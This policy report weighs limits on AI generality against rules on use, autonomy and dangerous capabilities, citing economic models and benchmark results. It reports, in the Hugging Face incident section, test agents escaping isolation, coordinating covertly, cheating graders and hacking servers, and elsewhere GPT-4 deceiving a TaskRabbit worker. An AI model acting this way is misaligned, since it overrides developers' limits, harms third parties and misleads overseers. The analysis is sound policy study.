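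Law can change any of these quantities. The table shows what happens to the break-even points, counting everything that the companies pay.

| Change | Break-even over all 100 uses | Break-even for one buyer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 billion tasks | 19 billion tasks |
| Tax or liability of $0.001 per task on the general model | 450 billion | 9.5 billion |
| One-off compliance cost of $500 million for its developer | 400 billion | 19 billion, unless the developer raises its price |
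| Safety case costing $10 million for each use of it | Specialised models cheaper at any volume | 9 billion |
| Running costs of both kinds fall by nine-tenths | 9,000 billion | 190 billion |

A tax moves money from companies to the government, so it does not change what society spends on computing. Liability is different if it reflects real harm. If each task on the general model causes an average of $0.001 of damage, society's break-even is 450 billion tasks, and liability makes companies act on that figure. Aguirre's strict liability would work roughly this way, except that nobody knows the average damage from a rare catastrophe.

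A modest charge on general models would lead only the largest buyers to switch. A firm that runs a million tasks a day and plans three years ahead would train its own model only if the charge exceeded 1.6 cents per task, over sixteen times the difference in running cost. For a firm with a thousand tasks a day, the charge would have to be about $17 per task. Most firms are small users, so a law that relied on price alone would have to make general models very expensive to drive them away.

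Small firms could, however, share a specialised model. If twenty firms need the same model, each pays $1 million, the same as it would pay to adapt the general model, and the specialised model is then cheaper overall because it costs less to run. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that when each American firm has to pay for its own computer vision system, automation is worthwhile for tasks that account for about 11% of the wages paid for work such a system could do. The proportion rises sharply if one service can supply every firm with the same task. The paper did not compare general with specialised models, but the finding applies as much to a narrow product with many customers as to a broad one.

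The largest omission from the example is the quality of the answers. If the specialised model's answers are worth a tenth of a cent more per task, the effect is the same as doubling the gap in running cost. In medicine, the difference in quality might be worth many dollars per task. A general model would gain just as much if its answers were better.

### How specialists come back

General-purpose and specialised computer chips have already competed in a similar way. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes how general-purpose processors held off specialised chips for decades because sales paid for improvements, which brought more sales. A company could design a chip that ran its own program much faster, but designing and making one with the latest technology cost about $80 million in 2018, and ordinary processors might have caught up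 by the time the company recovered the money.

Whether a specialised chip paid off depended on how fast general processors were improving. At the peak, general processors improved by 48% a year for the same money. A specialised chip that was 100 times faster then paid off only if the company needed about 83,000 of them, and one that was twice as fast only if it needed about a million. When the rate fell to 8% a year, these numbers dropped to 15,000 and 81,000, because a general processor now took nine years to make up a twofold disadvantage instead of less than two.

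For AI, this means that specialised models should do badly while general ones are improving quickly, and recover if progress slows. The comparison with chips is imperfect, because developers can rebuild a specialised model on a newer general one but cannot change a chip once it is made. This makes specialised models more likely to survive than specialised chips, but also makes them depend on general models. Thompson and Spanuth count graphics chips as specialised because they run fewer kinds of program than ordinary processors. Developers now train their most general models on these chips.

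Some recent work finds pressure towards smaller models even now. According to *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), economies of scale motivate the developers of foundation models, but a company that builds a product on one has to pay for every query, so it has an incentive to use a large model as little as possible. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) takes the idea further, on the grounds that generality costs energy, memory and time that most applications do not need. It proposes choosing the model with the highest value of

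P / (E + λC),

where P is performance in the domain, E is the energy used over the model's life, C is economic cost and λ is a weight that depends on the circumstances. As a rule for buyers this is incomplete. A model that scores 50 with a denominator of 1 would beat one that scores 95 with a denominator of 2, which nobody would want in cancer diagnosis. The stated aim is expert-level performance at low cost, but the formula sets no minimum.

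*Economy of Minds* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI agents bid in auctions for the right to work on financial questions. Most agents had only some of four tools, which searched company filings, searched the web, read web pages and retrieved information. When the experimenters added a generalist with all four, specialists continued to win many auctions. The paper attributes this to the generalist's instructions, which had to cover everything from formatting to accounting checks and became cautious and unfocused. The generalist differed from the specialists in its instructions and tools, so the result supports specialised products more than specialised models. A firm can build specialised products on a single general model.

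### Who gets the money

General models spread partly because their makers can profit from fields they know little about. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model a bargain between a generalist, who builds a model, and a specialist, who adapts it to one field. They first agree on δ, the generalist's share of the revenue. The generalist then brings the model's performance to α₀, and the specialist raises it to α₁. In the simplest version, revenue equals α₁, the generalist's costs are c₀α₀², and the specialist's are c₁(α₁ − α₀)², so each further improvement costs more than the last. Each side invests until another improvement would cost more than it brings in, which gives

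α₀ = δ / 2c₀ and α₁ = α₀ + (1 − δ) / 2c₁.

Suppose the generalist's cost parameter, c₀, is 1 and the specialist's, c₁, is 0.5, so the specialist can make improvements in its own field more cheaply. If the generalist took all the revenue, the specialist would have no reason to invest, and the generalist's profit would be 0.25. If it took only two-thirds, the specialist would invest and the generalist's profit would rise to 0.33. The generalist would therefore share revenue even if it could dictate the terms.

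Laufer and colleagues find that when there are many fields, each specialist does one of three things. Contributors improve the general model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out because the revenue would not cover their costs. One investment by the generalist improves the product for every participating specialist, so a better general model can turn abstainers into customers. In the basic economic model, a specialist that refuses a deal earns nothing. But a real specialist might train its own narrow model, and the generalist would then have to offer better terms or lose the field.

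These economics also affect how many companies will develop general models. Vipra and Korinek thought that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could, while competition would be intense among models behind the frontier. No monopoly has emerged so far, and Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading developers, though they still think economies of scale and scope may concentrate the market. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of that research for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counted at least 14 companies competing in October 2024.

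A concentrated market would give a regulator fewer companies to watch. It would also give those companies more money and more reason to lobby, and Vipra and Korinek warn that the companies might capture their regulators. They also warn that a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures throughout the economy. The cost example leaves out this risk, which is a reason to have many different models.

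### Whether the pressure is irresistible

"The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, supports the strong claim with examples from seventy years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but then general methods that could use more computation overtook them. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton expected the pattern to continue because computation keeps getting cheaper.

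Sutton's lesson is about general methods, but a general method can produce a narrow system. For example, a program can learn Go by playing against itself, without human knowledge of the game, and may still play only Go. A developer could therefore accept Sutton's lesson and still build specialised models.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that AI that only advises people will lose to AI that acts. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice, which slows any task and makes the tool unusable for work like high-speed trading. An agent may also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations are worth doing. This is a strong argument against Aguirre's hope that people will be content with passive systems. It gives little reason to expect general systems to beat narrow ones, since a trading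 agent can be both autonomous and narrow.

The most sweeping version of this argument comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Their paper *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that technologies arrive roughly when their prerequisites do, whatever anyone decides. For example, Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and professional armies.

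Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues think full automation is more like nuclear weapons, because companies and countries that settle for tools will fall behind. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

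The history shows that inventions are hard to prevent once they are possible. It shows much less about how widely people will use them, or when. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology. They also accept human cloning as a real counterexample, but discount it because cloning would take decades to bring any advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. But a generation is longer than the 20 years for which *A Narrow Path* wants to prevent superintelligence. A supporter of that plan could accept that general AI is inevitable in the long run and still ask for the delay. Barnett and colleagues' argument, like Gwern's, is also mainly about autonomy. It supports general systems only if replacing a whole worker takes a broad system, which is plausible for a manager but doubtful for a cleaner.

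*Technocalvinism*, the entrepreneur Luke Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, rejects total technological determinism and argues that people can advance some technologies ahead of others. The history of genetically modified crops gives this some support. Farmers in the Americas have made money from these crops since the 1990s, but European farmers grow almost none, because European law and public opinion have been against them. However, Europe imports a great deal of modified soya for animal feed. Its rules limited what its own farmers grew but had little effect on world output, which is a discouraging precedent if the danger from AI can cross borders.

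Ozone-destroying refrigerants, or CFCs, are a more encouraging case. They were profitable and used worldwide, yet governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. Regulation was partly responsible for the substitutes that Barnett and colleagues could say made this easy. DuPont, the largest producer, had wound down its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986 as an agreement came closer. A credible limit on general AI might likewise draw money into specialised models and make them better substitutes. The pressure to break the limit would then fall, unless rivalry between states kept it high.

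Companies do not always respond to a law as lawmakers hoped. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add a regulator to their bargaining model and replace performance with safety, which brings in revenue in the same way. Suppose that both cost parameters are 1 and the two companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.45, the generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.45 by itself or leave the market. The specialist complies because it can still make a small profit, and the final product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

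Laufer and colleagues find this effect under a wide range of assumptions when a weak rule applies only to the specialist. Setting suitable minimums for both companies can avoid this and even leave both better off, because each knows that the other will do its share. The rules they study concern safety, but a limit on generality could create a similar problem. If the law put the whole burden of proving narrowness on companies that adapt general models, the companies that make those models would have little reason to produce narrower ones.

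## The case for regulating use, autonomy or dangerous capabilities instead

Many people who want strict rules for AI think a limit on generality targets the wrong property. Some would regulate how people use AI. Others worry about systems that act by themselves, or about a few capabilities that could be used to kill many people, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They disagree with Aguirre about whether breadth itself makes an AI system dangerous or only tends to accompany the things that do.

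### Rules for uses

Laws about older AI products worked because those products had a lot in common. Programs that rank job applicants, score borrowers or screen tenants all help somebody make a decision about a person. They raise the same worries about discrimination and the right to an explanation, so one statute can cover them all, as Colorado's did in 2024. Wang and colleagues point out that the uses of a general-purpose model have no such common function. These uses share only the model's technical features, such as its size and training compute, so legislators who regulate the model itself end up writing rules about those features. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

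A compute threshold can miss a bot that spreads false stories but takes little compute to train, and companies can design around it. Wang and colleagues compare this to European law on genetically modified crops, which targets plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers avoided the rule by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which gave them the traits they wanted, although the resulting crops may be just as risky. Companies might avoid a limit on generality in a similar way, by putting twenty narrow models behind one text box and arguing that none of them is general.

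General models are also harder to test, because they have no single task to check and because they behave differently once a customer has fine-tuned them or given them new instructions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can judge this from the model alone.

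The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering security in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They describe an attacker who tricks an employee using a program that searches social media for likely victims, collects what they have posted about themselves and asks a language model for a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious by itself. The harm comes from combining them, and the model lacks the information to distinguish fraud from marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which also work against human fraudsters. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for the materials needed to make them.

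They do want governments to regulate AI where its use has serious consequences. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, without having to decide how intelligent or general the trading software was.

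Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say restrictions on powerful models can gain at most a few months, because models with public weights trail the best private ones by only that much. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable, since a bomb needs enriched uranium, and they see no comparable bottleneck for AI. Aguirre thinks advanced chips are one. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, for example by testing the security of hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. They admit the US government has been poor at this work.

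Wang and colleagues would allow a rule to target the technology itself, as an exception, if rules about its uses are demonstrably impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the rule would do more good than harm. They think catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI may justify such rules, as the risk of a meltdown does for nuclear power. A supporter of a generality limit could accept these conditions, but would have to show that the harm is attributable to the system's generality.

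### Breadth without agency

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, would keep AI systems general but remove their agency, meaning the pursuit of goals through action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI could learn persuasion, deception and programming from human examples or from training that rewards success. Even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could then be dangerous in a generalist agent with superhuman ability. Because nobody knows how to specify an agent's goals without loopholes, they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and has no goals of its own.

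The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with a probability. In symbols,

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will work. One theory, with a probability of 0.6, gives the drug a 90% chance, and its only rival gives it 20%. The system should answer 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. An AI that simply adopted the likelier theory would say 90%, which is the kind of overconfidence that the design is supposed to avoid.

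Several measures are meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. Its training does not reward answers for what happens after people act on them. *AI Safety* (2026) calls this "consequence-invariant training" and argues that it removes any incentive to manipulate people or conceal information. A forecast can also influence the event it predicts, as an election forecast might, so Bengio and colleagues would ask the system to predict a world in which it does not exist. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which Bengio wrote with colleagues at his organisation LawZero and several universities, adds a formal argument that such a system can predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. The system's training text comes with context about what each statement is evidence for, so the system can learn that somebody made a claim without having to treat the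 claim as true.

A Scientist AI could help researchers and supervise other AI systems. Before an agent installed a software patch, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the risk was too high. The permitted risk per action would have to be tiny because risk accumulates over many actions. If each action has an independent probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a risk of one in a million per action, the chance of disaster over a million actions is 63%. The supervisor would also have to judge actions together, since a harmful plan can consist of individually harmless steps.

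*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as a bet that developers can direct growing capability into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended agency. The case for it still rests mainly on theory. If it worked, the resulting system could be extremely general and capable. Aguirre's tiers would allow such a system after audits, but *A Narrow Path* would prohibit it if it were superhuman. Bengio and colleagues also see value in narrowness, and list specialised knowledge, a restricted range of actions and short planning horizons among the ways to make an agent safer.

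### Thresholds for dangerous skills

Leading AI companies already test their models for specific dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks capabilities in three areas and sets two thresholds for each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables experts to create highly dangerous new threats, or does the whole job without people |
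| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Acts as a superhuman AI researcher, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

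Under its framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches the High capability level, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

This approach is attractive because it directly targets the harms people fear most. A law that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities would not cover a chatbot with modest skills in a thousand subjects, but it could cover a specialised program that crossed a threshold. The companies' own frameworks are weaker than such a law because each company writes its own and can revise it, and none binds a university laboratory that builds a biological tool.

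### Whether breadth is itself dangerous

Biological design tools are the best evidence against treating generality as the source of danger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink distinguishes the risks of chatbots from those of these tools, which are specialised models that help scientists design proteins and other biological material. A chatbot might help less skilled people do what experts can already do, while a design tool might extend what experts can do and so increase the worst harm anyone could cause. Users would still need skill, materials and a laboratory. But the tools are narrow and usually passive, and under Aguirre's liability rules a developer could escape strict liability just by showing that its tool is narrow.

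Policymakers have occasionally taken this into account. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Narrow programs can also cause harm without anyone directing each step. Computer worms can perform only a few tasks, but they copy themselves from one machine to another and have done billions of dollars of damage.

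The evidence on the other side concerns systems that combine several skills. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), recount a test of GPT-4 that involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The researchers had enabled the model to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Arbel and colleagues caution that the details are somewhat opaque. Still, the model used conversation and deception to get past the puzzle, where a program that only reads images would have failed.

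The number of possible combinations of skills grows much faster than the number of skills. Ten skills make 45 pairs, while a hundred make 4,950, and a plan may use more than two skills. Most combinations are harmless, so these figures do not measure danger, but a safety inspector who has tested every skill separately may still miss a dangerous combination.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, however, the attacker combines the steps and could use a separate narrow tool for each. A general agent, by contrast, can combine skills with no person involved. On this evidence, breadth makes autonomy more dangerous, as Aguirre says, but it is unclear whether breadth does much harm without autonomy.

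John Burden and José Hernández-Orallo stated the theoretical version of this idea in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (2020). They proposed treating generality, capability and control (the system's influence over its environment and itself) as quantities that together help determine how safe a system is. Researchers can then ask how much an increase in generality adds to the danger when capability and control stay the same, which they cannot do if they only divide AI into narrow and general. The paper illustrates the measures with simple agents in a toy environment, so it does not show how large the effect is in real systems.

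### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release. OpenAI was running the model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The company had reduced the usual safeguards to see what its models could do.

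Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they got onto the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used the same service as a message board. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Some agents found the research paper about the test and concluded that a correct answer would not be enough, because the grading software would also check how they had obtained it. They looked for genuine solutions on other companies' systems. At Hugging Face, they used exposed login credentials and previously unknown flaws to take over servers.

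The agents gained nothing from the intrusion. Most of them already had the correct answer by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the grading software did not check how they got it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". At least one agent recognised that the task did not permit it to attack a real company and paused, but another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

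According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had seen activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Their analysis covered only 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so information about the preceding weeks comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

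Removing autonomy would have prevented the break-in, because a person approving every action would have seen an agent's request to enter another company's servers. But requiring approval would also have defeated much of the purpose of the test, which was to find out what agents could do alone. A milder restriction might have been enough. The agents responsible had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and OpenAI could have stopped them sooner or given them an acceptable way to abandon a task.

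Removing the dangerous capability would probably also have worked. Agents with little hacking skill might still have left one another messages and tried the exposed credentials, but they could hardly have discovered new flaws and taken over servers. But defenders want AI with these skills so that they can find the flaws first.

A generality limit would have prevented the Hugging Face incident only if it had been strict enough to rule out a competent automated security engineer. A program that could only probe the software it was given would not have read a research paper, guessed how the test was graded or negotiated with other agents. But a specialist in cybersecurity would need to read technical papers, write code and communicate with colleagues. Removing the agents' knowledge of medicine, tax law and French would not have made them any less able to break in.

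OpenAI could also have prevented it by isolating the test properly, without changing the model's abilities. In Burden and Hernández-Orallo's terms, the agents had far more control over their environment than their developer realised. One incident cannot settle which property matters most, because the model was general, highly capable and autonomous. The incident most strongly supports restricting what autonomous systems can reach, and only rather weakly supports restricting how many subjects they know.

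The incident also counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In 2025 they expected agents trained to pursue a single objective in open-ended situations to be more ineffective than dangerous, but OpenAI's agents were both ineffective and dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that companies would not trust an AI with important decisions until it had behaved well in less critical settings, but in this case the harm happened in a setting that was supposed to be safe.

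### What the alternatives would miss

The main weakness of regulating by use is that laws about hiring, medicine or trading would not have applied to an unreleased model taking a test on its developer's computers. Nvidia and IBM have proposed that existing regulators handle AI in their own industries, with airline regulators supervising airline AI, for example. The Center for AI Policy similarly objects that none of these regulators has an obvious duty to stop a system from evading its developer's control.

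Someone who favours regulating by use could reply that testing a hacking agent is itself a use. Governments already require laboratories to take precautions with deadly viruses before anyone falls ill, and they could do the same for AI laboratories. This seems right, but lawmakers would then have to specify which models need those precautions, and that would probably bring back some of the technical thresholds that Wang and colleagues want them to use sparingly.

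Regulating later uses is also difficult once anyone can download a model. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train.

A law that permitted passive systems and restricted autonomous ones would face the problem that people can easily make a passive system autonomous, as AutoGPT showed with ordinary language models. It could be just as easy with a Scientist AI, because a system that predicts the consequences of actions can also be used to choose between them. A short program could ask it about every available action a, pick the one with the highest value of

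P(goal achieved | a),

carry it out and repeat. The predictor itself would still have no goals, but the combination would be an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* accepts that its guarantees do not rule this out. A regulator would therefore have to control who could use the predictor and what software they connected it to. That may be feasible if a few companies keep the model on their own servers, but it would be very hard if the weights were public.

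Lists of dangerous capabilities have a different gap, because somebody must think of a danger before adding it to the list. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled a long catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, and warned readers not to assume it was complete. OpenAI knew that hacking was dangerous and was measuring it when the incident happened, but had not anticipated that agents working on separate tasks would set up a message board and adopt one another's goals. It now believes this behaviour grew out of training in which it had allowed agents to cooperate.

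Arbel and colleagues think surprises like this justify what they call systemic regulation, which applies to AI as a technology from research and design onwards. A regulator would have to approve new systems before release and could intervene over dangers that no specific law covers. Rules for individual harms would remain, but Arbel and colleagues consider them "brittle and porous" by themselves. Because nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst outcomes, they recommend a maximin strategy, choosing the policy whose worst plausible result is least bad.

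The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI is abnormal because even its developers do not know what abilities will emerge. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that precautionary rules restrict companies that have harmed nobody, and that supporters of such rules rarely say where the restrictions would end. The Hugging Face incident strengthens Thompson's point that AI can surprise its developers, but it does not show that a regulator would have noticed what OpenAI missed.

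Systemic regulation also helps supporters of a generality limit less than it first appears to. A model trained on a broad range of material is more likely to have unexpected skills, which is a reason to examine it more carefully. But a regulator that inspects every powerful system before release, including narrow biological tools, can look for those skills without first deciding how general each system is.

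## Where general models have displaced specialised ones, and where they have not

Limiting generality would sacrifice more capability in some fields than in others. AlphaFold, weather models and chess engines do jobs that general models do badly or not at all. General models have overtaken specialised systems in other fields, including medical exams, programming contests and olympiad mathematics.

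People call three different things "specialised AI", so finding that a general model outperformed a specialised one means little unless we know which kind it was. A narrow model, such as AlphaFold, is trained for only one task. A tuned general model is a broad model given further training in one field, and it usually keeps most of its other skills. A narrow product, such as an airline's booking chatbot, is a general model with instructions and filters that restrict it to one job. A strict limit on generality would not affect AlphaFold, but it would deprive the makers of tuned models and narrow products of new general models to build on.

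### Financial text

Bloomberg, which sells financial data, announced BloombergGPT in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text. It was therefore a general model with an unusual amount of financial training data, rather than a narrow one.

*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores with those Bloomberg had published and with those of small models that researchers had trained for individual tasks. The last row below gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed items and false alarms.

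| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive or negative | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the mood of news and posts about a particular subject | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Identifying how two named entities are related | 47 | No score | 56 |
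| Answering a series of questions that need calculation | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks for which both have scores. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-4 is larger, so the result does not show that the financial training was useless, and a Bloomberg model of the same size might have won. But the reason matters little to a buyer, who in 2023 would usually have got better answers from GPT-4.

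The small models did much better. They led on three of the six tasks, all of which involve attaching fixed labels to text. The model that found names was a conditional random field, a statistical method from 2001. It scored 83 after training on similar agreements but only 17 after training on general text, which is worse than GPT-4 scored with no examples. A narrow model's accuracy can fall sharply on documents that differ slightly from those it was trained on.

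GPT-4's biggest advantage was in calculation. On a related test of single questions about company accounts, it answered 78% correctly when asked to reason step by step, compared with 69% for the small specialised model and 91% for human experts.

### Medical questions

Google's Med-PaLM 2 was the leading medical language model for most of 2023. Google made it by fine-tuning a general model, PaLM 2, partly on practice questions from the tests later used to evaluate it. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a simple prompt that included five sample questions.

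Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without any further training. Their method, Medprompt, first had GPT-4 explain its answer to each question in a practice set, and discarded the explanations that led to a wrong answer. For each new question, software found the five most similar practice questions and put them in the prompt with their explanations. GPT-4 then answered the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt used the most common answer. Apart from the one-off work of preparing the explanations, this took fewer calls to the model than Med-PaLM 2, which had used as many as 44 for one question.

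Nori and colleagues say that the method makes no specific use of medical expertise. This is true of the procedure, which they also used on law and accounting questions, but it relied on a bank of medical questions with correct answers attached. The researchers worked at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. GPT-4's lead was not always large. On 500 questions about biomedical research, it scored 82.0% with Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 scored 81.8%, a difference of one question.

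A more basic problem is that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 differed in many ways besides medical training. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) avoided this by comparing seven medical language models with the models they were built from. Each pair had the same design and size, and only one model had extra training on medical text. The researchers also searched for the best prompt for each model separately, since a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. With three sample questions in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The rest were statistical ties.

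*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) then extended the study to ten medical models and to questions about real hospital notes, which are full of jargon and grammatical errors. On these notes, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons with general models and lost 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the practice questions for each test, the medical models did better on medical knowledge, by an average of 1.6%, but not on the notes.

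The most likely explanation is that the general models had already been trained on the same medical articles. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that extra medical training gave a clear advantage to earlier, much smaller language models. Developers of general models seem to have removed this advantage by training on nearly everything.

All of this evidence concerns multiple-choice or similarly closed questions, and the models are now old. It compares general models with general models adapted for medicine, which did worse. It does not cover narrow medical models, such as a program that only looks for tumours in scans.

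### Programming contests

OpenAI has documented a case in which its own specialised system was ahead and then fell behind. Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, gives competitors ratings similar to those in chess. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the general model o1 reached a rating of 1673, better than 89% of competitors. OpenAI then trained o1 further on hard programming problems to create o1-ioi for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The extra training raised the rating to 1807. Filtering out programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and a more elaborate way of choosing between programs raised it to 2214.

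Specialisation therefore added 541 points, about three-quarters of which came from software around the model rather than from tuning. In this report's terms, o1-ioi was a tuned general model inside a narrow product.

OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached a Codeforces rating of 2724 without the contest software built for the specialised o1-ioi. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that produced the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs, the limit for human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, in the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, had it write about 1,000 programs for each, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. They scored 396, above the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. In training, o3 had also learned on its own to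 write a slow but simple program and check the fast one against it.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because o3 had much more training than o1, and OpenAI ran the test itself after the contest. Even so, specialising o1 made it much better at contests, and waiting for the next general model made an even bigger difference.

Contest software remained useful for weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA researchers used a similar routine of generating, grouping and ranking programs with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights OpenAI had published. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, the first time this had been done using a model with public weights.

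### Olympiad mathematics

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* announced results from two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. McKay reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Scores Silver at International Math Olympiad* that together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. The systems had the advantage over students of receiving the problems as formal statements that a computer could process. The journalist Scott Nover reports that they also had unlimited time, while students get four and a half hours per session.

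A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of DeepMind's general model had won gold. It solved five problems and scored 35, working in ordinary language and, as Maginative reports, within the time limit. OpenAI had just announced the same score for one of its models.

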